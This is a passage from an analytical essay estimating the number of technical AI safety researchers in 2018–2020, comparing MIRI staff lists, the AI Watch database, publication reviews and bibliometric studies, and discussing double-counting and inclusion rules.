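Earlier statements fit this figure. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) expected about ten hires to roughly double its research staff. Farquhar had counted seven research fellows at the end of 2016. MIRI hired at least five people for research in 2017: Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, named in the fundraiser, and Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, named in MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). It also lost some staff that year.

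One or two more people had joined by the time Mindermann counted. *Summer MIRI Updates* (MIRI, 2018), dated 1 September, announced two new full-time research staff, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) instead lists Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett as the year's additions. Shlegeris had probably arrived before the end of 2017, in which case the 11 already include him. Payor and Kmett probably joined too late for Mindermann's count, because MIRI announced Kmett in late November and introduced Payor in its *December 2018 newsletter* (2018). That gives 12 research staff in September 2018, or 13 if Shlegeris was not among the 11.

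MIRI's "research staff" included engineers. From 2017 it mainly sought programmers who could implement experiments, and Liptrap and Tarleton were its first hires for those jobs. Shlegeris and Weinstein-Raun had also been software engineers. Leaving out all four reduces the count from 12 to 8. This is a strict rule, since MIRI called Shlegeris a researcher and its newer lines of research depended on building software. Counting only people with PhDs would divide the staff differently. Liptrap, an engineer, had a doctorate in mathematics, while MIRI's *Our Team* describes Demski, one of its main researchers on agent foundations, as still completing his.

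Mindermann's main total therefore comes to between 37 + 8 = 45 and 37 + 13 = 50 people.

This count excludes MIRI's support staff. The September update names five people in operations, including a contractor in Canada whom MIRI regarded as full-time staff. Counting everyone at MIRI as a safety researcher would have added at least these five.

It also excludes people who did research for MIRI without joining its staff. MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018 for about two and a half months each on average, or just under two years of full-time work in total. Alex Appel, a contractor and summer intern, wrote four of the decision theory posts that MIRI listed for that year. Five people wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, one of MIRI's main publications of 2019, but only Scott Garrabrant was on MIRI's research staff at the time. Evan Hubinger was an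 intern, and the other three were outside collaborators.

MIRI's budget would have been a worse guide to its number of researchers than its staff list. Its spending rose 79%, from $2.1 million in 2017 to $3.75 million in 2018, while its research staff grew about 27%, from about 11 to about 14. Much of the extra money went on recruitment workshops, internships, raises for existing staff and about $300,000 for a new office.

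### The 38 part-time researchers

Mindermann didn't say how much time the 38 part-timers gave to safety. If they averaged a quarter of their working time, they contributed 38 × ¼ = 9.5 FTE, or 19 if they averaged half. The table adds these figures to the main group's total, on the assumption that everyone with a safety focus worked on it full time.

| | With 8 at MIRI | With 13 at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
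| Without the part-timers | 45 | 50 |
| Part-timers at a quarter of their time | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Part-timers at half of their time | 64 | 69 |
| Part-timers as one person each | 83 | 88 |

The total depends more on how much time part-timers are assumed to have spent on safety than on whom to count at MIRI. The strict and generous figures for MIRI differ by five people, but assuming that part-timers spent half their time on safety instead of a quarter adds 9.5 FTE. Part-timers made up almost half of the people on the list and, on these assumptions, did between 16% and 30% of the work.

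FTE figures can also understate or overstate the amount of safety work. A professor who spends a quarter of her week on safety may supervise two students who work on it full-time. If the list omits the students because they are not yet at "PhD level", the professor's quarter understates her group's safety work. The figure can also be too high, because a researcher may label as safety work a project he would have done anyway, as Open Philanthropy suspected of some applicants for Future of Life Institute grants.

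Mindermann's total stays below 100 even with every part-timer included, which is consistent with Wiblin's limit of the year before. His main group of 45 to 50 is close to the 50 full-time technical researchers that McAleese attributed to Vox. These two figures may not be independent. Mindermann had shared his spreadsheet with a group run by the career advisers whom a journalist would naturally have asked, and if Vox's article already included the number when it came out in December 2018, it was published three months after his count. There is no direct evidence that Vox used the spreadsheet.

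Arnold had wanted to compare the number of safety researchers with the number of people making AI more capable. Another LessWrong user suggested 10,000 for the second group, based on attendance at two large machine learning conferences (about 8,500 and 4,000) and the size of Google's AI division (about 2,000 researchers). This user would have been surprised if a careful estimate differed by more than a factor of ten. With 50 safety researchers, the ratio is 200 to 1, but it could range from 20 to 1 to 2,000 to 1 if the 10,000 figure is off by up to a factor of ten. Counting all 88 people changes the central ratio to about 114 to 1, which is a small difference compared with that range.

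### What outsiders could not see

Arnold noted that the safety field, unlike AI as a whole, was probably small enough to count its researchers by hand. Daniel Filan, then at CHAI, doubted that most people interested in AI alignment could do it. He said many organisations were opaque about how many people they employed and who was on which team. He guessed that few outsiders knew how many interns or new doctoral students CHAI took in a year, and he was not confident that he could name everyone on OpenAI's safety team without someone to correct him.

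Filan estimated from a "quick mental count" that CHAI's Berkeley branch had the equivalent of 8 to 11 researchers focusing on AI alignment in 2018. He found even his own group hard to count, because new doctoral students had arrived in August and some summer interns had stayed on.

Mindermann had probably already counted many of these researchers, so adding them to his total would count some people twice. If all 8 to 11 were among his 37, that leaves only 26 to 29 people for DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain, FHI, the other universities and the independents. If he required a finished doctorate, fewer people at CHAI would have qualified, and more of the 37 would have worked elsewhere. The two figures are also hard to compare because Filan estimated working time over a whole year, while Mindermann counted people in one month.

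A count that included interns would have been noticeably larger in August 2018 than in September, when most of them had probably left. In late August, research interns from MIRI and CHAI met for a weekend workshop in Berkeley. *CHAI Students at Workshop on AI Alignment* (CHAI, 2018) lists seven participants from MIRI and five from CHAI, together equal to about a quarter of Mindermann's main group. MIRI's summer programme ended that month. Sources differ on the number of MIRI interns, as MIRI itself reported six for the summer, with another due in the autumn.

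Filan's range also suggests how precise any total could be. Although he worked at CHAI, his upper and lower figures were about 16% either side of the midpoint. The same margin on a total of 50 would give a range of 42 to 58. Errors for different groups would partly cancel out if they were unrelated, but an outsider's errors probably weren't, because it is easier to miss a new student or an engineer than to count someone who doesn't exist. The 45 to 50 range is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty about MIRI.

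Staff pages don't solve the problem. In a version of *Our Team* from some years later, MIRI calls its list of research staff "non-exhaustive". The list omits Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote much of MIRI's research but appear under leadership. It also includes Katja Grace, whose AI Impacts project is strategy research. Publications had become less useful too, because by late 2018 MIRI kept most new results internal unless it decided to release them.

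Arnold replied to Filan that he hadn't meant the counting would be trivial, but he hadn't thought of asking someone at each organisation for an approximate number and adding these up. That would get around much of the secrecy about teams, since someone at OpenAI would know who worked on safety there. The organisations would still have to agree on how to count. Otherwise MIRI might report all its research staff, including engineers, while CHAI reported full-time equivalents and a company reported everyone who had helped with a safety paper. Independent researchers would have no organisation to report them. Someone also seems to have linked to AI Watch, a website that records people and organisations in the field, and one participant thought it at least partly answered the question.

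## The AI Watch database and the problem of counting people twice

AI Watch is public, unlike Mindermann's spreadsheet, so anyone can look up the names in it. Issa Rice started the website in October 2017, and Sebastian Sanchez, Amana Rice and Vipul Naik contributed data. Naik also paid for the work, and in 2023 Mati Roy paid for the time Rice had spent answering questions about the site. Leech took a figure of 778 people from it in 2020, and Hilton later used it for 80,000 Hours.

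Rice set out to track a community rather than to count researchers. Rice's introduction to *AI Watch* describes a listing as "mostly a sociological indication" that a position or organisation has ties to the people concerned with AI safety and claims to work on the subject. Rice does not assess whether the work makes AI safer.

### What a record contains

Each record describes one position that one person held at one organisation. According to the copy of the site's code on uithub, a record has fields for the job title, start and end dates, subject of the work and type of employment, which can be full-time, part-time, intern, board member, adviser or volunteer. Another field gives the reason for linking the position to AI safety. The work itself may concern safety, or the employer may be trying to build artificial general intelligence or studying global catastrophes. Rice also records some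 unrelated jobs to follow people as they enter and leave the field.

One person can therefore have several records, even at a single employer. Andrew Critch has two at Encultured AI, one as part-time chief executive from December 2021 and another as full-time chief executive from March 2022.

AI Watch has "no firm criteria for inclusion", according to its *About* page. Rice looks for people with original public work on AI safety, which can be a couple of blog posts, and also notes whose names come up often in discussions. Rice also includes office managers at safety organisations, although the same job elsewhere would not qualify them. If an organisation is building general AI, Rice tries to add only its safety staff, but adds everyone if outsiders can't tell who works on safety.

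That last rule produces very uneven lists. In June 2024 Rice listed 363 people at OpenAI and six at Google Brain, probably because the safety researchers at Google Brain were easier to pick out. The difference is a poor measure of the relative sizes of the two safety teams because it reflects how much outsiders could see, which was Filan's complaint about counting the field by hand.

Some of the other lists contain few researchers or none. Rice lists 170 people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington. The 64 names at the Future of Life Institute include the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda. Theiss Research, a non-profit that employs scientists in many fields, has seven people on the site. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Long Ouyang, also worked at OpenAI. The other five include an administrative assistant and a physicist who worked on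 imaging for aviation security, both of whom have AI safety recorded as their cause in the underlying data.

The database also omits some people who should be counted. Rice wrote on the *About* page that it covered the main organisations and that those still missing were mostly individual researchers, former staff and interns. These omissions matter most for the years before 2021, when the field was small and individual researchers and interns made up more of it.

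### From 9,061 positions to a number of people

The copy of the site last updated on 16 June 2024 has a summary table of 9,061 positions. Rice had not recorded a subject for 8,928 of them, or 98.5%, and had marked only 49 as technical research. Those 49 are positions from any year that somebody happened to label, and one of them is labeled "unrelated" to AI safety. The count therefore doesn't measure the size of the field, and it is close to the 45 to 50 people in Mindermann's main group only by coincidence. Rice warned readers that the table would be useful only in the future.

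The total of 9,061 probably includes thousands of jobs that have nothing to do with AI. Since June 2018 the database has also supplied a second site, Org Watch, which covers positions outside AI safety. Rice's *About* page for Org Watch calls its inclusion criteria "completely arbitrary". The files shared by the two sites list staff at farmed-animal charities and longevity companies. AI Watch's own lists cover 155 organisations and add up to only about 2,060 pairings of a person with an organisation.

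Of the people in those lists, 199 appear at more than one organisation. Christiano has the most, with ten, followed by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell with seven each. Mindermann himself appears twice, at CHAI and FHI. Together, these 199 people account for 295 surplus entries, so removing the repeats reduces the total by about 14%:

2,060 − 295 ≈ 1,765 names

This is still more than twenty times the number of people on Mindermann's full list, which includes part-timers. Double-counting therefore explains little of why AI Watch is so much larger than the other counts. Nearly all of the difference comes from the inclusion rules and the addition of people who joined after 2020.

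The dates are too incomplete to pick out the positions held in an earlier year. Of the 9,061 positions, 1,109 have no start date and 6,172 have no end date. A blank end date can mean that the person still holds the job or that nobody found out when they left. Recorded dates show 5,738 positions starting in 2020 or earlier and 2,026 ending by then, which leaves 3,712 apparently still held at the end of 2020. Even for the two sites together, that is far too many if most of those people had in fact left.

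Recorded starts don't show how fast the field grew either. They rise from 257 in 2014 to 931 in 2021, then fall to 534 in 2023, although AI companies were hiring heavily in those years. The fall is most likely because the compilers had not yet added all the recent starts. The earlier rise may be partly due to the site's launch in 2017, since current staff are easier to find than people who left years before.

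### The table of agendas

Rice also compiled a table of 15 research agendas, with the people and organisations associated with each. It is the closest public equivalent to a list of researchers by agenda. Four agendas have nobody listed: inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, preference learning and imitation learning. The other 11 have 23 entries between them but only 21 people, because Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky each appear twice.

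Sorting these people by the object and method of their work gives the following result.

| Type of work | Agendas | Entries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | embedded agency; learning-theoretic alignment | 4 | 4 |
| MIRI's machine learning agenda | alignment for advanced machine learning systems | 4 | 3 more |
| Other machine learning | iterated amplification; debate; factored cognition; recursive reward modelling; interpretability; counterfactual reasoning | 13 | 12 |
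| Conceptual work | comprehensive AI services; ambitious value learning | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody attached | the four named above | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 21 |

The four people in agent foundations are Yudkowsky, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy. The first three come under embedded agency, MIRI's name for the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Kosoy's agenda is about learning, but she works on it by proving theorems about idealised agents, so it belongs under agent foundations rather than machine learning.

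Yudkowsky also appears under the machine learning agenda that MIRI announced in 2016, along with Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. The last three are hard to place because their agenda was about machine learning systems, but they worked for the institute most closely associated with agent foundations. Classifying them by their work gives 4 people in agent foundations and 15 in machine learning, while classifying them by employer gives 7 and 12, which raises the share of agent foundations from 19% to 33%.

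Of the 12 people listed under other machine learning agendas, Christiano, Dario Amodei and Buck Shlegeris are there for iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to train a system to match what a person could do with the help of many copies of an earlier system. Christiano is listed again under debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Six more people are listed under recursive reward modelling, in which a system learns from human judgements of its behaviour and earlier systems help people judge tasks they couldn't assess alone. The remaining three are Andreas Stuhlmüller, who studied how to break hard questions into small pieces; Christopher Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks; and Jacob Steinhardt, who is listed under counterfactual reasoning.

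The last two people, Eric Drexler and Stuart Armstrong, worked at FHI. Drexler argued that advanced AI could develop as a collection of specialised services instead of a single agent. Armstrong considered how an AI might infer everything a person values. Their work was conceptual and fits neither camp well, though Armstrong arguably belongs with agent foundations because he often used formal models of agents.

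These proportions are not reliable estimates for the whole field. The table has 21 of the roughly 1,765 names on the site, and Rice entered them separately from the job records, which do not include research agendas. Rice seems to have taken the names for at least one agenda from a paper's author list. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published in November 2018, lists the same six people, in the same order, as the table does under recursive reward modelling. An author list includes people who helped with a paper and then did something else, and leaves out anyone who joined the agenda afterwards. It can also include people with different employers. Rice gives Google DeepMind as the organisation behind recursive reward modelling but lists one of the six, David Krueger, only at CHAI and FHI.

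The table omits people from both machine learning and agent foundations. It lists nobody under cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns what a person wants by working with them, although this was a major topic at CHAI. Geoffrey Irving, who was lead author on the 2018 paper that proposed debate, is listed among OpenAI's staff but not in the table. Under agent foundations, the table leaves out Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who wrote that agenda's founding document. Filling the four empty agendas would probably add more people to machine learning than to agent foundations, but the table doesn't show how many more.

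It also has no dates, so the 21 people may never all have worked on these agendas at the same time. It lists MIRI's 2016 agenda alongside DeepMind's from November 2018, and it puts Shlegeris under an OpenAI agenda, although the only employers the site gives for him are MIRI and Redwood Research, a later safety organisation.

### Removing the duplicates

Double-counting matters more in a small list of leading researchers than in the whole database, because well-known people tend to have more affiliations. The average person on AI Watch is listed at 1.2 organisations, while the 21 people in the table of agendas have 53 affiliations between them, or about 2.5 each. Adding up staff lists from several years could therefore count this group as 53 researchers instead of 21. Four steps would prevent this error.

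1. Make one row for each person. Names need checking by hand, because people appear under different versions of them. AI Watch's instructions for contributors include a search for people with the same surname at one organisation, which would find Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes, who are the same person, in the list for CHAI. It would also flag Dario and Daniela Amodei at OpenAI, who are brother and sister. And it would miss Olah, who is "Christopher" at Google Brain and OpenAI but "Chris" at Anthropic, because it compares names only within an organisation.

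2. Choose one date and keep only the positions that people held on it. Where a start or end date is missing, an archived staff page from around that time may settle the matter. If it doesn't, the compiler can give two totals, one with the uncertain cases and one without.

3. Give each person one main employer, normally the one that took most of their working week. Board seats, advisory roles and past jobs can stay in the notes, but they should not add to any organisation's total.

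4. Divide each person's research time among agendas, so that the fractions add up to one. To get full-time equivalents, multiply the fractions by the share of a full working week that the person spent on safety.

Christiano's ten listings show the effect of each step. Restricting the count to September 2018, the month of Mindermann's count, removes the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which did not exist yet. Counting him only under his main employer at the time, OpenAI, leaves one listing. If he divided his time equally between amplification and debate, he counts as half a person under each. This changes the totals for the two agendas but not the total for machine learning, which includes both.

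Yudkowsky has one entry in agent foundations and one in machine learning, so how he is counted affects the comparison between the two groups. Counting him as half a person in each splits the 21 people into 3.5 in agent foundations, 15.5 in machine learning and 2 in conceptual work. Counting him fully in both would give 4, 16 and 2, a total of 22. An error of one person is small, but it equals a quarter of the agent foundations group, and a reader comparing the two groups would have no warning of it.

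The fractions are the weakest part of the procedure, because outsiders rarely know how researchers divide their time. An equal split is a convention and may be badly wrong for someone who wrote one paper on an agenda and then left it. Papers are an unreliable guide because they often discuss several agendas. In Rice's records, the paper on reward modelling is tagged with seven agendas, including debate and imitation learning. Listing all six authors under every tag would create 42 entries for six people.

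### Earlier versions of the data

A copy of the database from 2018 to 2020 would avoid some of these problems, since it could not contain anyone who joined later. Such a copy should be recoverable, because Rice keeps the data as text files in a public git repository, which stores past versions of every file. ecosyste.ms' *AI Watch and Org Watch*, an entry in a software catalogue, dates the repository to 24 October 2017, the day after Rice began development. Its history should therefore cover the whole period, unless somebody has rewritten it.

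The current files are no substitute, because contributors have kept revising them, and many entries are marked as reviewed in 2025. The website's code takes the date it shows, 16 June 2024, from the latest change to the repository, so the date does not mean that anyone had checked all 155 organisations by then. Each organisation has a separate date for its last major update.

An old version would list the people Rice had found by a certain day rather than the people working then, and Rice wrote on the *About* page that many start and end dates were still missing because they were hard to find. It might be best to combine the two, taking the names from a version from late 2018 or 2020 and the dates from the latest one, since contributors have had years to fill them in. Whoever compiles the count would still have to read up on each person to decide who did technical research and on which agenda.

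Rice had a similar idea. The project's list of possible features includes a graph of how many people have entered and left AI safety, and a tool for comparing years. The section for comparing years contains only the words "Coming soon" in the copy of the code on uithub, which includes changes from 2025.

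## Counting the authors of published safety research

AI Watch records people and the jobs they held. Another way to count researchers is to list the safety papers and posts from one year, count each author once, and sort the works by topic. Readers can then check the total by looking up what any listed person wrote.

Three projects gathered material for such a count: a series of annual reviews, a bibliographic database and a statistical analysis of several years' writing. None gives a total number of authors, so readers have to work it out from the lists.

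### Larks's annual reviews, 2016 to 2020

Larks is the pseudonym of a donor with a background in institutional investment who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He reviewed the field every year from 2016 to 2020, beginning with *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* and *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. To help other donors, he compared each organisation's research with its budget, much as a securities analyst would assess a company.

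Larks included work that was mainly about AI or about risks to humanity's survival in general, a test he admitted applying subjectively and imperfectly. He gave priority to organisations that readers might donate to and, for lack of time, left out much research from elsewhere. CHAI published far more than most groups, and he covered only a sample of its work. Even so, *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review* says he evaluated a large fraction of the research from 2020. His coverage also widened over the years. In 2018 he added several groups and read more of the literature, so a longer list of authors that year wouldn't by itself mean the field had grown.

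The reviews are of little use for counting staff. In 2020 Larks gave no headcount for MIRI, CHAI, FHI, DeepMind, OpenAI or Ought, a San Francisco non-profit that studied how to break hard questions into easier ones, but he gave spending where he could get it. MIRI spent $6.05 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020. CHAI's spending fell from $2 million to $1.65 million, and Ought spent about $1.2 million each year. Spending was again a poor guide to hiring. In 2020 CHAI spent about 20% less than it had budgeted because of the pandemic, and MIRI paid for places outside Berkeley where its researchers could live and work together.

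Larks also began asking organisations whether anyone significant had joined or left, and found them far more willing to mention arrivals than departures. A running total based on their answers would become too high over time because it would miss departures, just as missing end dates inflate AI Watch's count.

His lists of publications are more helpful. In 2020 he wrote a paragraph on each of just over 100 works and gave nearly all of them a topic tag. Only 28 have one of the tags below, which cover most of the technical research. The rest are mainly about strategy, forecasting, politics and ethics, so a count of everyone in the review would be mostly people outside technical AI safety.

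| Larks's tag | Works in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Value learning | 7 |
| Amplification | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction) | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 6 |

Only two of the six works on agent foundations came from MIRI. Two more came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studied how AI systems might cooperate, and one each came from FHI and CHAI. One of the Center on Long-Term Risk papers included experiments with learning agents, so it could equally count as ML-based.

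Larks chose his tags informally and warned that a work might fit several. In the 2019 review, which Leech drew on for his own estimate, Larks tagged *Risks from Learned Optimization* as agent foundations, although it is about machine learning systems that develop goals in training. He tagged one of Vanessa Kosoy's theoretical papers as machine learning safety. Sorting the papers by object and method would swap their tags. The tags also changed between the two years, so tracing an agenda's growth through them would require tagging the works again.

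Counting authors by organisation can again produce duplicates. Of the 23 works that Larks listed under FHI in 2020, six have one of the technical tags, and five of those six have co-authors at DeepMind or OpenAI. For example, *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* has four authors: Stuart Armstrong of FHI, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg. Larks filed it under FHI because he normally sorted works by first author. A compiler who credited FHI with all four and then added DeepMind's staff would count some of them twice.

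### Riedel and Deibel's database

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) used a more explicit rule. It included works that were motivated by concern about the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, that added something of substance on the subject, and that were intended for researchers. It excluded papers that their authors would probably have written without that concern. Works didn't have to be peer reviewed, but blog posts had to be fairly well known.

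Like Farquhar's rule, this one depends on motive, but Riedel and Deibel applied it to each paper separately. A professor could therefore be listed for one paper but not another, regardless of who funded the work. Riedel and Deibel acknowledged that judging motive is subjective, but accepted this because the alternative was to include every paper on topics such as adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a trained system), which researchers mostly study for other reasons.

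Riedel and Deibel divided the works in their database into technical safety, which includes both machine learning and agent foundations, and "meta" safety, which covers forecasting, governance and deployment strategy. Finer categories were a planned improvement. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of formally written research from 17 organisations between 2016 and 2020, about 360 items. They gathered the other items, about 570, less systematically.

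Their figures for technical research in the last two years give three different trends.

| Technical works | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from anywhere | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| All works, including blog posts | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 19 papers from outside the organisations in 2019 and 32 in 2020. If these numbers are right, a list of authors from the safety organisations alone would have missed a growing part of the field. Riedel and Deibel had little confidence in the numbers. The drop in technical papers affected CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, the largest contributors of technical work, and was mostly in conference papers. Conference papers on meta safety had increased, which made them doubt that the pandemic was the cause. They also suspected they had not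 yet found all the 2020 papers, since researchers report new work to their employers late and review articles cover only what already exists.

The database's dates can also place researchers in the wrong year. It lists a preprint under the date it first appeared, then switches to the publication date once a journal accepts it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, was available by 2017 but is dated 2020. A count for 2020 would include both men for work they had finished years earlier, and a count for 2017 might miss them.

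Since the database is available as a spreadsheet, a reader could extract the authors and remove the repeats. The number of papers alone is a weak guide to the result:

distinct authors = papers × average authors per paper ÷ average papers per author

If the 92 formal papers of 2019 averaged four authors each, and each author worked on an average of two of them, 184 people wrote them (92 × 4 ÷ 2). With averages of three authors per paper and three papers per author, the total is half that, 92 people. Both sets of averages are invented, but either would be plausible for a small field.

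### Five clusters of alignment research

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to sort the research. They began with Riedel and Deibel's database, added papers from other bibliographies, and collected posts from several websites. For the main analysis they used the two largest sources that did not overlap: the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for specialists, and arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, often before peer review.

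A language model converted the title and abstract of each article into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that articles on similar subjects get similar lists. A standard method called k-means then divided the articles into five groups. It assigns every article to the nearest of five central points, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. The researchers chose five because further groups improved the fit only slightly, and named the groups after skimming the articles and looking at who had written most of them:

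- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment, usually after reinforcement learning;
- alignment foundations, about the basic concepts and formal theory;
- tool alignment, about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models;
- AI governance;
- value alignment, about learning what people want and acting on it.

The foundations group is the closest match to agent foundations, but it is broader. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes it as also covering causal incentives (what a training process gives a system reason to do) and natural abstractions (whether different minds would form the same concepts). Kirchner and colleagues charted each group's share of the articles by year but did not print the yearly percentages, including those for the foundations group in 2018 and 2020.

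Six researchers had more than 60 articles each, while most of the others had only a few. Publishing was most uneven in alignment foundations, where comparatively few people wrote much of the work, mostly on the Alignment Forum. The share of articles in alignment foundations would therefore overstate its share of people. The five groups' author lists also overlap, since Armstrong published heavily in all of them.

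The foundations group may be less isolated than it appears. In a companion post, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues warned that formatting differences between forum posts and papers biased the grouping. Since most foundations work appeared on the forum, the algorithm may have grouped texts partly by writing style. They also found that adding papers they had initially missed filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment.

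Those missing papers had also made the number of arXiv papers appear to fall in the most recent years, because the bibliographies behind the first version of the data dated from 2020 or earlier. The team trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers they cite, ran it on arXiv's AI section, and kept everything that scored at least 75%. The data then showed a rapid rise instead of a decline. This makes it more likely that the 2020 drop in Riedel and Deibel's count was partly due to papers being discovered late, though a classifier also includes some papers that their rule about motive would exclude.

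### MIRI's private research

A classifier cannot find unreleased work. In November 2018, MIRI announced a policy of usually releasing a result only when it expected a particular benefit to safety, because it worried that some findings could help people build dangerous systems. Larks accepted that such secrecy might be necessary, but pointed out that donors could not tell it apart from a failure to produce anything worth publishing.

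The policy soon made MIRI's publications a poor guide to its size. Its research team was due to reach 20 people in February 2020. Larks described three forum posts from that year, one each by MIRI's Evan Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. He picked posts he found insightful, so others at MIRI may have published too, but he said many of its researchers published little or nothing. Apart from blog posts, the only MIRI papers Riedel and Deibel found for 2020 were old preprints that had finally reached a journal.

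The missing people should not all be counted as agent foundations researchers, because the policy also applied to MIRI's newer projects, for which it had been hiring software engineers. Two of the three posts Larks chose, Garrabrant's and Demski's, were about agent foundations, so that work may have remained more visible than the rest. In December 2020 MIRI announced that its main line of research since 2017 had made too little progress and that some staff would leave. Someone could have joined MIRI in 2018, worked there full time for two years and left without appearing in a list of authors.

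MIRI had the most explicit policy of keeping work private, but other groups did so too. OpenAI had become more selective about what it released, and Larks noted that much discussion in the field took place in private documents he couldn't read.

### Who enters the list too easily, and who never does

Occasional co-authors inflate a count most. Larks's 2020 review includes a volume on AI governance with more than 50 authors, which is more people than Mindermann's whole main group. A technical count would exclude that volume, but machine learning papers cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Larks also covered OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model, and joked about how many authors it had. Most of the work in that paper was on making the model more capable, so including everyone who signed it would wrongly count many of OpenAI's other researchers as safety researchers.

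An author list can miss engineers, managers and people between projects, who may work on safety all year without being named on a paper. It can also miss doctoral students, who may take a year or two to finish a first paper. But it rightly excludes some people whom a grant list would include. For example, Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students in AI was not meant only for safety research. Larks looked up the 2018 recipients and found, going by their abstracts, that more than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020.

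Team size distorts the comparison between agendas too. Suppose ten people work on machine learning safety and ten on agent foundations. The machine learning researchers work in pairs and write five papers, each with four more coauthors who do no other safety work. The agent foundations researchers each write a post alone. The author list then has 30 people in machine learning and 10 in agent foundations, a ratio of three to one between groups of equal size. If half of the agent foundations researchers keep their work private, the ratio becomes six to one. Pseudonyms have a slight opposite effect, since someone who posts under one name and publishes papers under another is counted twice. One of the most prolific authors in Kirchner and colleagues' table appears only as "Diffractor".

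Someone compiling a count could require at least two technical works within two years, which would remove most people who only helped with a paper. The rule would also remove new doctoral students and nearly everyone at MIRI, who would have to be added back from staff lists. Some people on those lists would not meet the publication rule, so the count should record why each person was included. Readers could then see how much of the total depended on publications and how much on staff lists.

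## Gavin Leech's estimate of 2020 and the question of academic research

Riedel and Deibel left out papers that researchers would have written even if they had no concern about AI safety. Gavin Leech, a doctoral student, thought that such counts missed a great deal of useful work. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, which he published in July 2020, estimates how much academics in neighbouring areas contribute to AI safety without aiming to. The post won fourth place in the Effective Altruism Forum's monthly prize. The judge who announced the result for CEA praised Leech's reasoning but was unsure what to think of his tentative conclusions.

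Leech compared the dedicated safety field with academic AI research in general. He called the dedicated field "EA safety", after effective altruism, but included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI as well as MIRI, FHI and independent researchers. He guessed that about a third of the dedicated work took place at universities, and he kept all of it in that group to avoid counting it twice. His figures for the dedicated field also include strategy research, so they are too broad for a purely technical count.

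### Four overlapping lists

To get an idea of the size of the dedicated field, Leech gathered four lists.

| List | People | Who is on it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | 94, of whom 37 full-time | people who had posted there since late 2018 |
| Larks's 2019 review | about 110 | AI researchers who published that year |
| 80,000 Hours' Google group on AI safety | 400 | almost entirely junior people |
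| AI Watch | 778 | a raw count with many false positives |

The totals can't be added, because the same people appear on several lists. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, for example, was probably on at least three. The number of people who posted on the Alignment Forum or were in Larks's review is between 110, if everyone who posted was also in the review, and 204, if nobody was on both lists.

The two longest lists are the least useful. The Google group is probably the one where Mindermann had shared his spreadsheet, and most of its members seem to have been hoping to enter the field. Leech warned that the AI Watch figure included inactive people and people who worked on other threats to humanity.

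Larks's list is better evidence, since everybody on it had published something. Leech estimated that the 2019 review covered about 50 paper-sized pieces of work, or 2.2 researchers per piece. At that rate, about 200 people would have written the 92 formal technical papers that Riedel and Deibel found for 2019. That is probably too high, because the same authors appear more often in a larger collection.

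### Two different groups of 37

Leech's 37 full-time researchers are easily confused with the 37 in Mindermann's count of September 2018, but the numbers match by chance. Leech counted only people who had posted on one online forum, which left out every full-time researcher who never posted there. Unlike Mindermann, he set no minimum qualification and didn't treat MIRI separately. Adding MIRI brings Mindermann's main group to 45 to 50. The two figures therefore don't show that the field stayed the same size for almost two years.

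Many such researchers probably worked at companies and universities. One person can write up an idea and post it to the forum in a day or two, while a team at DeepMind or OpenAI would more often publish a paper with several authors, most of whom had no reason to post about it. Kirchner and colleagues later found that most work on the foundations of alignment appeared on the forum, so a list of its contributors is likely to overstate the share of researchers working on agent foundations. MIRI's policy of keeping results private has the opposite effect, because some of its staff would have had nothing to post.

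The count of 94 also covers everyone who had posted at any point in a period of at least a year and a half, so some of them may have left the field by July 2020. Leech described the 37 as full-time "to my knowledge", so the other 57 could include full-time researchers whose hours he didn't know. If those 57 spent an average of a quarter of their working time on safety, the list represents about 51 full-time equivalents, or about 66 if they spent half.

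Besides using these lists, Leech estimated the dedicated field from the top down, starting with everyone in effective altruism and filtering by interest in AI risk, direct work on it, and the share of their time they gave. He also attempted a headcount from the bottom up. He later called the headcount one of the most informative parts of the exercise, because many organisations he would have expected to do a lot of work on the risks of advanced AI turned out not to.

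### How Leech estimated the academic contribution

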